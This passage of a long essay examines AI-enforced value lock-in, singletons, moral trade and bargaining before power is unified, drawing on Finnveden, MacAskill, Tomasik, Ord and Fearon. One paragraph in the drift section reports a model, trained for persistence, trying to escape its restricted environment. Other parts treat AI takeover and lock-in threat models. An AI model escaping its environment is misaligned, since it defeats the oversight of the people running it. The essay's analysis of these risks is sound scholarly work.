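Existing language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions with three wrong answers each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for random guesses. More accurate models had more similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while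 the best single model was right 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 gave the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority did not always choose it.

Voting works better when the voters make different mistakes. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a gain of 17.9 percentage points on a set of mathematics problems from taking the most common answer among one model's repeated attempts. Those attempts differed by chance, whereas copies of one stored mind would all share its original misunderstandings.

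Finnveden and colleagues claim only that voting removes drift that is "effectively random". To find systematic problems, they would compare copies with different experiences and ask less informed copies to question better informed ones. This could expose a belief that the copies had picked up along the way, but it couldn't easily expose a mistake in the original mind, because every copy would share it. The institution would then preserve a mistake that its founders never intended.

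### Learning, drift and stagnation

Resets and votes would matter less if an AI's values were separate from everything it learned, for example if its goal were a fixed formula that no new fact could alter. Human values, though, seem to be spread across many intuitions and habits of thought, and a new argument can change them. Current AI also doesn't cleanly separate its values from what it learns. OpenAI trained one model to keep working for very long periods without giving up. In *openai shares some alignment problems*, thezvi interprets the company's account to mean that the model applied this persistence to the limits of its restricted environment and tried to escape, so training meant to change how it worked also changed what it was willing to do.

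Even if a goal is fixed, the meaning of its terms can shift as the world changes. Suppose the founders wanted to preserve democracy, and people later learn to copy minds. Someone who makes a thousand copies of himself might claim a thousand votes. A stored judge would have to learn a lot about this new world before ruling, and the ruling could depend on who explained the world and in what order.

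The institution could give many fresh copies different summaries and check whether they agreed. It could also ask a less informed copy whether a better informed one had broken a rule that was never supposed to be broken. But a copy that changes its position after learning more may have drifted from the original values or may have understood them better. Finnveden and colleagues say the answer depends on the original goal, so if the founders left this unclear, the institution could not tell which had happened.

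An institution mainly worried about value drift could avoid the problem by learning less. It could use simple AI systems to recognize troublesome arguments and keep its other systems away from them. It could also stop all philosophy that might produce such arguments. At the extreme, it could halt technological and social change so that it never met a situation its founders hadn't considered. The researchers are especially confident that a civilization could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so even if it stagnated completely.

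Plants, animals and other complex life will probably die out in one to two billion years as the Sun evolves, and the Sun will probably consume the Earth in seven to eight billion. An institution that stopped inventing before it could travel to other stars might be unable to leave the Earth in time.

This trade-off is less severe than it appears. Finnveden and colleagues think that purely technological progress is unlikely to cause value drift, so halting philosophy alone might be enough to prevent it. The institution could also take 10 million years to develop interstellar travel, checking its systems at every step, and use only 1 per cent of a billion years. Settling a few neighbouring star systems would be enough for it to outlast the Earth. Once it reached technological maturity, it would have no more inventions to adapt to.

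If anyone could build AI systems more capable than the institution's own loyal ones, somebody might use them against it. The institution might therefore have to forbid research on superior AI for as long as it lasted, even if it welcomed progress in medicine or spaceflight.

### Whether reflection would lead to the same values

Whether an institution stopped doing philosophy would also affect which values it could preserve. Finnveden and colleagues concede that institutions that kept reflecting might eventually behave in very similar ways, whatever values they started with. This could happen if there are moral truths that any sufficiently careful thinker would accept, or if all agents find reasons to cooperate with distant agents they could never meet. In either case, only institutions that refused to investigate some questions could preserve any of a wide variety of values.

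Philosophers still disagree about ethics after more than two thousand years, which is evidence against quick convergence. It is weaker evidence about minds that could think for a million years or improve their own reasoning. Convergence also needn't lead to the best values. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill's essays treat the best possible future as a narrow target that humanity may well miss.

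Even if reflection would lead everyone to the same values, the people in power would have to allow that reflection. MacAskill thinks a dictator would be less likely than an open society to reflect at length, since a dictator never has to hear an opposing argument. A ruler who was sure of being right might see no reason to risk a change of mind. Founders who expected convergence could guard against this by permanently protecting the freedom to argue while leaving the conclusions open.

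### Disasters, rebels and aliens

The third claim concerns whether anything could overthrow the institution once it is dominant. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a one-in-10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or permanent collapse. At that rate, humanity would have a 37 per cent chance of avoiding such a disaster for a million years. An AI civilization should do much better, partly because biological diseases wouldn't affect it. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten people worldwide mainly by filling the air with dust, which blocks sunlight and kills crops for years, but machines could run on nuclear power or stored fuel.

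To prevent rebellion, the institution could at the extreme assign a loyal AI system to watch each person. The researchers estimated that renting computing power roughly equal to a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, constant surveillance would have cost about $88,000 per person per year, or $700 trillion for eight billion people, several times world output. Prices would have to fall about 600-fold to reach Bostrom's hypothetical $140. The price of computation has historically fallen 6-fold to 300-fold per decade, so this would take 11 to 36 years if the trend continued.

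Such close surveillance might not be necessary. The institution would mainly have to keep people from building weapons of mass destruction and from leaving for parts of space it didn't control. Finnveden and colleagues are least sure about cybersecurity. Storing identical systems in many places protects against an earthquake, but a hacker who found a flaw in one might be able to use it against all of them.

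The researchers also accept limits that no amount of surveillance would remove. The institution might meet a stronger alien civilization, although the models they rely on suggest that humanity's descendants won't see any aliens for billions of years. The second law of thermodynamics implies that usable resources will eventually run out. A physical event could disrupt the whole universe, such as a "Big Rip", in which cosmic expansion tears matter apart, though standard cosmology doesn't predict one. Setting aside encounters with aliens, the researchers think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

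### Lasting effects without a singleton

In 2025, MacAskill listed mechanisms by which events this century could affect the future for as long as civilization lasts. Most of them could operate while power was still divided.

| Mechanism | How it could make values or power last | Does it need a singleton? |
|---|---|---|
| AGI-based institutions | AI systems interpret and enforce a constitution indefinitely | No. A single country could do this at home, or several could enforce a treaty |
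| Immortality | The same people or digital minds stay in power | No |
| Design of new beings | Creators choose the preferences of AI systems, and perhaps of children | No |
| Self-modification | People permanently fix their own beliefs or preferences | No |
| Extreme technological advancement | New inventions no longer upset the existing order, and rulers make fewer mistakes | No |
| Global concentration of power | Competition no longer forces change | Yes in the extreme case, though a few actors could also share most of the power |
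| Defence-dominance | Each power can hold what it has against any attacker | No |

MacAskill imagines that Stalin could copy his mind in the 1950s, so that every member of the Politburo, the police and the army could have been a copy of him. Longer human lives alone might have much less effect. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by researcher Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age.

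If a dictator could design new beings and choose the preferences of every future citizen, they would all support the regime, and even surveillance could become unnecessary. A democracy could cause a milder form of the same problem if each generation raised the next to share its moral views, which would remove one of the ways moral beliefs have improved.

Under defence-dominance, which is similar to the defensive advantage Assadi describes, whoever claimed the most star systems first could keep them. This could preserve a division of power that began almost by accident. MacAskill estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output.

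A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* objects that several lasting institutions with conflicting values might fight, and that natural selection would then determine which survived. A strong enough defence would prevent this. Without one, a country that had locked in its values would remain vulnerable to its rivals. As MacAskill recognizes, those values would then last indefinitely only if the country eventually dominated the world or kept a share of global power.

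None of these mechanisms has to be perfect at first. MacAskill describes a government that can secure its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the government has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in the first period, and the risk halves in each later period, its chance of never losing power is about 81 per cent. If the risk stayed at 10 per cent per period, the government would eventually fall, but it would still have a 12 per cent chance of lasting more than 10 million years because each period is twice as long as the last.

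MacAskill expects this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future will be, mostly through events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This is a personal estimate, and he isn't confident that the events he lists will occur. Treaties enforced by AGI, for example, would require each country to verify that all of the other's police and military AI systems had the treaty as their goal. To do that, inspectors would have to read a system's goals from its internal workings, which nobody can do yet.

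## A settlement between value systems before power is unified

Such a treaty is worth having only if each party does better under it than by fighting for everything. Suppose two value systems compete for sole control of the future, each with an even chance of winning. The winner will form a singleton and use everything within reach as it likes, and the loser will get nothing. Before that happens, the two sides could agree to divide the resources or carry out a joint plan.

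Even if cooperation matters less once a singleton exists, the two sides still have to choose between a contest and a deal before then, and that choice may matter more to each side than a large change in its odds of winning.

### What a deal is worth to each side

If a side's ideal outcome is worth 1 and total defeat is worth 0, each side in a winner-take-all contest with even odds has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, whatever it values. The worth of a deal depends on what the sides want and how quickly they become satisfied.

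| What the sides want | Contest | Deal |
|---|---|---|
| The same resources, with every unit worth as much as the last (utility equals the share) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The same resources, with diminishing returns (utility is the square root of the share) | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Different things, and a joint plan gives each side 80 per cent of its ideal | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| The same resources, with increasing returns (utility is the square of the share) | 0.5 | 0.25 |

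The essayist Brian Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, gives an example of the first row, in which one agent wants only paperclips and another wants only staples. Each values half the universe for certain exactly as much as an even chance of all of it, so a deal helps them only if fighting would waste resources. If fighting destroyed 20 per cent of the resources, each could expect 40 per cent of the universe on average, compared with 50 per cent from a peaceful split.

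With diminishing returns to resources, both sides gain from a settlement even if fighting would waste nothing, and the weaker side gains more in proportion. If utility is the square root of a side's share of resources, a side with a 1 per cent chance of winning everything has an expected utility of 0.01 from fighting, but a guaranteed 1 per cent share would give it 0.1. Its rival's utility would rise from 0.99 to about 0.995. Tomasik's extreme case is a person who wants only one immortal copy of herself. The copy would need only a tiny fraction of cosmic resources, so her chance of getting it is roughly the chance that the deal goes through.

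For the third row, Tomasik imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who would remove most wildlife habitats to end the suffering in them. The two sides could compromise because the ecologists may care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of insects, so the welfarists could leave them what they value most. Tomasik supposes that this compromise would give each side about 60 per cent of what it wants, which is less than the 80 per cent in the table but still better than a 50 per cent chance of getting everything.

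Agents with increasing returns to resources would rather gamble than settle. For example, someone who thought the value of a happy brain grew with the square of its size would prefer an even chance of getting all the matter in the universe to a guarantee of half. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

### Moral trade

The philosopher Toby Ord describes similar deals on a smaller scale in *Moral Trade* (2015). He defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In one of his examples, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares mostly about animals, and her friend Paul gives 10 per cent of his income to fight global poverty but eats meat. Paul becomes a vegetarian, and in return Victoria gives 1 per cent of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice for something the other cares about much more, and both think the world is better for it.

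Direct opponents can also trade if they agree about something else. Ord imagines one person who plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and another who plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. The donations would roughly cancel out. If both people think well of Oxfam, they can give it the $2,000 instead.

On a cosmic scale, the gains could be much larger. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of a majority with ordinary moral views and a minority of total utilitarians, who want to create as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could turn the Milky Way into a pleasant place to live and leave all the other reachable galaxies to the minority. Both would get nearly everything they wanted. Two groups could also use the same resources to create a "hybrid good" that both value. For instance, if one valued only bliss and the other mainly wisdom, they might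 build a society of people who were both blissful and wise.

Groups with similar values may have less to offer each other. Suppose Annie and Bob both care most about worship, but of different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. Annie can trade with Claudia more easily than with Bob, because no act of worship can serve both gods. Forethought therefore expects little gain from trade between views that value every additional galaxy equally and have precise but different ideas about how to use it.

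The total potential gain depends on how many people would hold such views. Most people's wants are limited today, and Assadi cites the researcher Ben Garfinkel's argument that prosperity makes conflict less appealing because people become satisfied quickly enough. But people who were millions of times richer might turn to any remaining wants that could never be fully satisfied. These needn't be altruistic, and Forethought mentions collecting galaxies and building endless shrines to oneself. It also estimates that billionaires give away only about 6 per cent of the income their wealth could earn, which suggests that getting richer doesn't reliably make people generous.

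### How the sides would divide the gains

Tomasik argues that no side will accept less than it expects from a contest, so a deal has to give the stronger side more, however unfair that seems. This still leaves a range of possible deals. One standard way to choose among them, proposed by the mathematician John Nash, is to maximize the product of the two sides' gains over what each would get without a deal.

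Suppose the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning and the welfarists 20 per cent, and score each side's outcome from 0 to 100. In Tomasik's illustration, if a deal gives the welfarists *x*, it can give the ecologists up to 100 − *x*²/100. The product of the gains is then

(*x* − 20) × (20 − *x*²/100)

which is largest when *x* is about 33. The ecologists get about 89, so both do better than the 20 and 80 they expected from a contest. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with future suffering, makes the same general point in *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation*, that compromise can give each side more than its fractional share of power.

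Because the terms depend on power, the sides may disagree about when to settle. A small movement that expects to grow has reason to wait. Tomasik compares it to a start-up deciding whether to sell, and notes that waiting can also leave it worse off. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that two years later. Waiting too long may also make a deal impossible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them before AI progress accelerates sharply. People may also ask for less in an early deal, while their wants are still limited.

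Bargaining is also dangerous because it allows threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice could threaten to mistreat many of them unless Bob gives her what she wants. Even if he gives in, Bob will probably wish that Alice had never been able to bargain with him. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the result may be worse for him than if she had won control and ignored animals. Forethought warns that even a small share of resources used to carry out threats could destroy most of the future's value if bad things count for more than good ones. A single ruler has the advantage of avoiding this danger, because there is nobody left to threaten or be threatened by.

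### Why the sides may fight anyway

If deals are so attractive, wars are puzzling. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon tried to explain why states fight even when their leaders are rational. He showed that, under very broad conditions, there is a settlement that both states would prefer to a costly and risky war.

The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* gives the example of Strongland, which has an 80 per cent chance of beating Weakville in a war. Suppose they are disputing 100 units of territory and each would lose the equivalent of 10 units by fighting. Strongland can expect 70 units from a war and Weakville 10. Both would therefore prefer any peaceful division that gives Strongland between 70 and 90.

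*Rationalist Explanations for War* identifies two main obstacles to finding such a division. One is that each state has private information about its strength and resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it. Suppose Weakville has a secret weapon and believes its chance of winning is 50 per cent. It will insist on at least 40 units. Strongland, which knows nothing about the weapon, will insist on at least 70, so no division of the 100 units will satisfy both. Weakville could announce that it has the weapon, but it would have a reason to say so even if it had no weapon. Proving it might help Strongland build a defence. Assadi points out that the United States might have trouble proving that its nuclear forces could survive a surprise attack without revealing how to destroy them.

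The other obstacle is that a state may be unable to commit to keeping a deal. Assadi imagines two countries that agree one of them has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. They could give that country 60 per cent of the disputed resources, but that would make it stronger, and it might then demand the rest. The weaker country may therefore decide to fight now, while it still has a 40 per cent chance.

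The obstacle is greatest when the winner would gain permanent control. A state that breaks an ordinary treaty still has to deal with its neighbours, but a singleton could break its promise to the loser without fearing anyone. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. The Baruch Plan faced a milder form of the same problem because neither power could be sure what the other would do after gaining from the early stages.

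Moral trade adds a difficulty that Ord calls counterfactual trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul wouldn't have given up meat anyway, and even Paul may not know whether he would have. In a contest for control, the ecologists might offer to set aside some habitats for robot animals that they had always intended to build. The welfarists would then be making concessions in return for something they would have got anyway.

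People also sometimes refuse deals that would benefit them. Tomasik notes that offering people money can make them less willing to compromise on an issue they hold sacred, but that they are more willing to give way if the other side concedes something it holds sacred. Fearon's account doesn't include this obstacle because he assumes that decision-makers are rational.

### Whether better technology would help

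Technology might ease the problem of private information. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. If someone could adapt it to weapons, Weakville might prove that it could resist an attack without showing how. Assadi also considers reliable lie detectors, which would let leaders demonstrate their resolve, and AI assistants that could negotiate more complicated deals than humans can. But better technology could also improve deception, and he thinks it is too early to be confident whether verification or deception will advance faster.

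Commitment is harder. One proposal is for countries to put large sums in escrow with a third party, which keeps the money if they break the agreement. This could work for an environmental treaty, but it would be useless against a country about to become a singleton, which could seize the money along with everything else.

Rivals might instead build machines together to enforce their agreement, if each could be sure that the other hadn't tampered with them. A 2015 programming contest showed that such tampering may be hard to detect. Contestants had to write software that only appeared to verify honestly whether an object was a nuclear warhead. The winning program looked harmless but could approve an object with very little fissile material as a warhead, so a country could have got credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

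The most promising solution may be to build the compromise into the technology before anyone wins, so that no one has to rely on the winner's promise. Tomasik suggests that before anyone sends probes into space, the factions could agree on one set of instructions for every probe to carry. No faction would then gain by sending more probes than its share. Two projects could also merge and build a single AI with their compromise as its goal, as in the treaties that MacAskill imagines. The sides would then have to enforce the deal at an earlier stage, when each can still walk away or retaliate if it catches the other cheating. They would still have to build the system correctly and check it before switching it on.

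A merger of this kind would itself create a singleton whose values included the deal. Cooperation would have determined those values, even if it played little role afterwards.

### What is left of cooperation once one side rules

If the sides don't make a deal and one wins outright, the loser no longer has any bargaining power. The winner might still have several reasons to take others into account, but none is as reliable as a rival that can fight back.

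The ruling values may include concern for other people, and a kind ruler might give the losers more than they would have got from a deal. This would be generosity rather than cooperation, since the ruler needs nothing in return, and the losers would get only what the ruler thought was good for them. The ruler's concern may also depend more on the presence of rivals than it seems to. Forethought points out that people have practical reasons to conform to the moral views around them. For example, under heavy pressure from the American government, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after its president announced a divine revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. A ruler who holds decent views partly because others expect it might not keep them once nobody else's opinion matters.

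The winner may also have made promises on its way to power. Some people would keep them because they think breaking a promise is wrong. Ord observes that this makes them attractive partners, while people who judge acts only by their results are harder to trust. On most versions of their theory, they should break a deal whenever that would do more good, if nobody can enforce it and breaking it wouldn't damage their reputation. A singleton would have no enforcement or loss of reputation to fear, so it could be trusted to keep its promises only if it valued keeping its word for its own sake or couldn't change the goals it had before it won.

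A ruler also needs people who know things that it doesn't. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that much of the knowledge an economy needs is tacit, so workers and consumers couldn't write it down for a planner. In a market, people reveal this knowledge when they choose among goods at various prices. Goldstein and Salib accept that computers can combine far more information than any human planner could, but they doubt that AI could replace the choices that produce the information. A singleton with a planned economy might therefore serve its people badly even with enormous computing power.

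This gives the ruler a reason to let its subjects trade, but only if it cares what they want. A ruler that wanted paperclips wouldn't need to know which shoes people prefer, and if loyal AI systems did all the work, it wouldn't need the workers' knowledge either. Its dependence on subordinates would therefore do little to protect them, even though this is the kind of ruler they have most reason to fear.

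### Colonies, aliens and the speed of light

Distance could bring back bargaining between equals. Tomasik considers a federation across the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies about 110 million light-years wide. Representatives sent as radio signals from the edge would take 55 million years to reach a congress at the centre, and its decisions would take as long to return. If the galaxies stayed within reach of one another for a trillion years, there would be time for roughly 10,000 rounds of talks, though Tomasik notes the expansion of space might reduce the number. Within the Milky Way, a round would take about 100,000 years.

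Inspection would be a greater problem than slowness. Those in control of a distant galaxy could destroy the inspectors and report that all was well, and the centre wouldn't find out for tens of millions of years. Tomasik thinks a mixture of factions in every galaxy would be safer, because they could watch one another locally. A singleton with one value system would have no such mixture, and if its colonies' values drifted apart, it could end up surrounded by colonies that no longer shared its values.

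A cautious singleton could respond to this by never founding colonies that could threaten it, or by sending out only AI systems whose goals it had tested thoroughly. It couldn't prevent aliens from existing, but it might not meet them for billions of years. If it expected to meet them, it would prepare mainly by gaining strength, which it would probably want to do anyway. Habits of fair dealing might be useful then, but the singleton could study negotiation shortly before the meeting, so it seems to have little reason to practise them on its subjects until then.

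### Cooperation without contact

A more unusual argument applies even to agents who can never meet. If the universe is large enough, it may contain many agents who reason much as the singleton does but are too far away to affect it. The singleton's choice is then evidence about what they choose, just as a person who decides to vote learns something about whether like-minded people are voting. In evidential cooperation, the singleton would act on this evidence by spending some of its resources on what distant agents value, because doing so is evidence that they are doing the same for it.

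Suppose the singleton can give up 10 units of what it values to produce 30 units of what a distant agent values, and the distant agent faces the same choice. Let *q* be the amount by which the singleton's decision to help raises the probability that the other agent helps. The singleton expects to gain 30*q* − 10 units by helping, so helping is worthwhile if *q* is greater than one third. If the two reason identically, *q* is 1 and the gain is 20 units.

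Many decision theorists reject this reasoning because the singleton's choice has no effect on the other agent. Whatever that agent does, the singleton ends up with 10 units fewer if it helps. On this view, the singleton has no reason to help just because helping would be good news about what distant agents do. The singleton would also have to guess what agents it has never observed would value, and it couldn't check its guess. *q* may be small for an AI with an unusual design, since few other minds would reason in the same way.

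If the argument works, it gives a singleton the only reason to cooperate that does not weaken as the singleton's power grows. The strength of that reason would depend on the singleton's theory of rational choice and on how many similar agents exist.

### A fixed procedure instead of fixed values

These limits apply most clearly to a ruler with one set of goals. A democratic singleton, such as the world republic Bostrom mentions, could fix its decision-making procedures and let its citizens choose the goals. Bargaining over goals would then continue within the singleton instead of between sovereign states.

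A simplified example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a thousand people share power and have a dollar each. Each gets 1 unit of satisfaction from a dollar spent on themselves and 0.01 from a dollar that anyone spends on protecting nature. Acting alone, each would keep the dollar. If all of them agreed to spend it on nature, each would give up 1 unit and gain 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. A dictator with the same tastes and all thousand dollars would spend everything on himself, because he would have nobody to make such an agreement with. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives this kind of gain as a tentative reason to distribute power widely and to help people coordinate.

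Goldstein and Salib defend markets and democracy as the best way to govern even a civilization spread across much of the universe. They imagine many levels of federation, with rules that become weaker as they cover a wider area, and planets that largely govern themselves. In their view, democracy corrects errors, lets people with reasonable but different views compromise, and makes revolution less likely because it commits those in power to sharing wealth in future.

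The argument about revolution looks weak for a singleton. Rulers have a reason to make that commitment only while the poor might otherwise rebel successfully, and a singleton can by definition defeat any internal threat. A democratic singleton would need some other reason to stay democratic, such as a constitution that its police and army would enforce against the government.

Voting isn't enough to protect a minority's values either. Forethought notes that a majority might ban something it cares little about, even if a minority considers it extremely valuable. People may also vote to show loyalty to a group instead of judging the policy. Rules that allowed minorities to trade votes or keep their own territories would reduce the first problem. Such rules are also a choice of values, but they exclude much less than a fixed goal for the whole universe would.

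### Whether everyone might come to agree

People would not need to bargain over ends if they all came to hold the same values. Some readers of Forethought's drafts thought that even a global dictator could have a good chance of producing an excellent future, because he would eventually work out what was best and want to do it. If a singleton instead formed through moral convergence, a possibility Bostrom raises, nobody would need to rule over people who disagreed. As Assadi notes, even people with identical goals may have trouble sharing information and supervising joint work, so they would still need some coordination.

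Forethought doubts that such agreement is likely. Present agreement on health and wealth is little evidence for it, because these help with almost any goal. Two people who walk from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles. People's values may diverge in the same way as they reflect on them, especially if they can redesign their own minds.

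The disagreement could persist whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, most people may find them so strange that they would refuse to act on them even after learning them. If there aren't, people who start from different intuitions have little reason to reach the same views. Forethought gives the example of two people who both become classical utilitarians and so think that only happiness matters. They would still have to agree on which of a vast range of possible experiences are the happiest and what kind of brain or computer produces them most efficiently.

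There are also reasons for optimism. Many moral disputes rest partly on factual mistakes that better evidence could correct, and AI might be much better at moral reasoning than people. But a ruler may only want AI to help achieve the aims they already have, which is what politicians usually want from their advisers.

### How much is lost if the ruling values are slightly wrong

If we can't count on convergence, it matters how bad a small error in values would be. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) gives a reason to expect that values that are 90 per cent right would produce a future much less than 90 per cent as good as possible, because value may be the product of several factors instead of their sum.

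Suppose that the value of the future depends on ten things, such as how happy people are, how many of them there are and how they treat other creatures, and that a ruler gets each of them 80 per cent right. If the ten add up in equal shares, the future is 80 per cent as good as it could be. If they multiply, it is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent, as good. If the ruler instead gets nine perfectly right and one completely wrong, adding gives 90 per cent and multiplying gives zero.

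Technology could make small errors more harmful. People who think that wellbeing consists of pleasure and people who think it consists of getting what one wants can agree today that diseases should be cured. With enough control over minds, the first group might create constantly blissful beings with hardly any desires, and the second group might find such lives nearly worthless. Their disagreement hardly affects policy now, but it could eventually determine what kinds of lives fill whole galaxies.

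Goldstein and Salib think this literature neglects institutions. They compare it to the work of Karl Marx, who identified real problems in early industrial economies and concluded that only radical change could prevent a crisis. Liberal countries instead developed welfare states, wages rose, and unforeseen kinds of work appeared. In their view, people don't have to describe the best future in advance if their institutions let them keep finding better ones.

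This is a good reply when the people harmed by a mistake can do something about it, as industrial workers could by striking, voting and changing jobs. It is less persuasive when the victims can't act. Forethought estimates that people kill about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't strike or vote. Designers might also create digital workers that never complain and even enjoy their servitude, so neither prices nor elections would reveal that anything was wrong. Institutions could still correct such mistakes, but only if enough people with money or votes cared about them.

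The size of the loss also depends on which moral view is correct. On a view that is easy to satisfy, a small part of the universe might be enough for a nearly ideal future, even if other people used the rest badly. On a view that values every galaxy equally, giving 99 per cent of them to the wrong purpose loses about 99 per cent of the value. According to Forethought, MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He raised this to nearly 10 per cent after considering arguments about convergence and trade, and later settled on 5 to 10 per cent. These are one philosopher's judgements, but they indicate how much value he thinks trade might recover.

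Trade could recover the most value where a mistake takes few resources to fix. Suppose the likely winner's values are right except that they ignore the welfare of digital workers, and that this would reduce the value of the future to 10 per cent of its potential. Suppose also that treating the workers well would take 1 per cent of all resources. A minority that cared about the workers and expected to control 2 per cent of resources could give the winner half of its share in return for protecting them. That would raise the value of the future to nearly 100 per cent of its potential, and the winner would lose nothing. But the minority would have to make the deal while it still controlled its share, because once power was unified the winner could take that share without offering anything in return.
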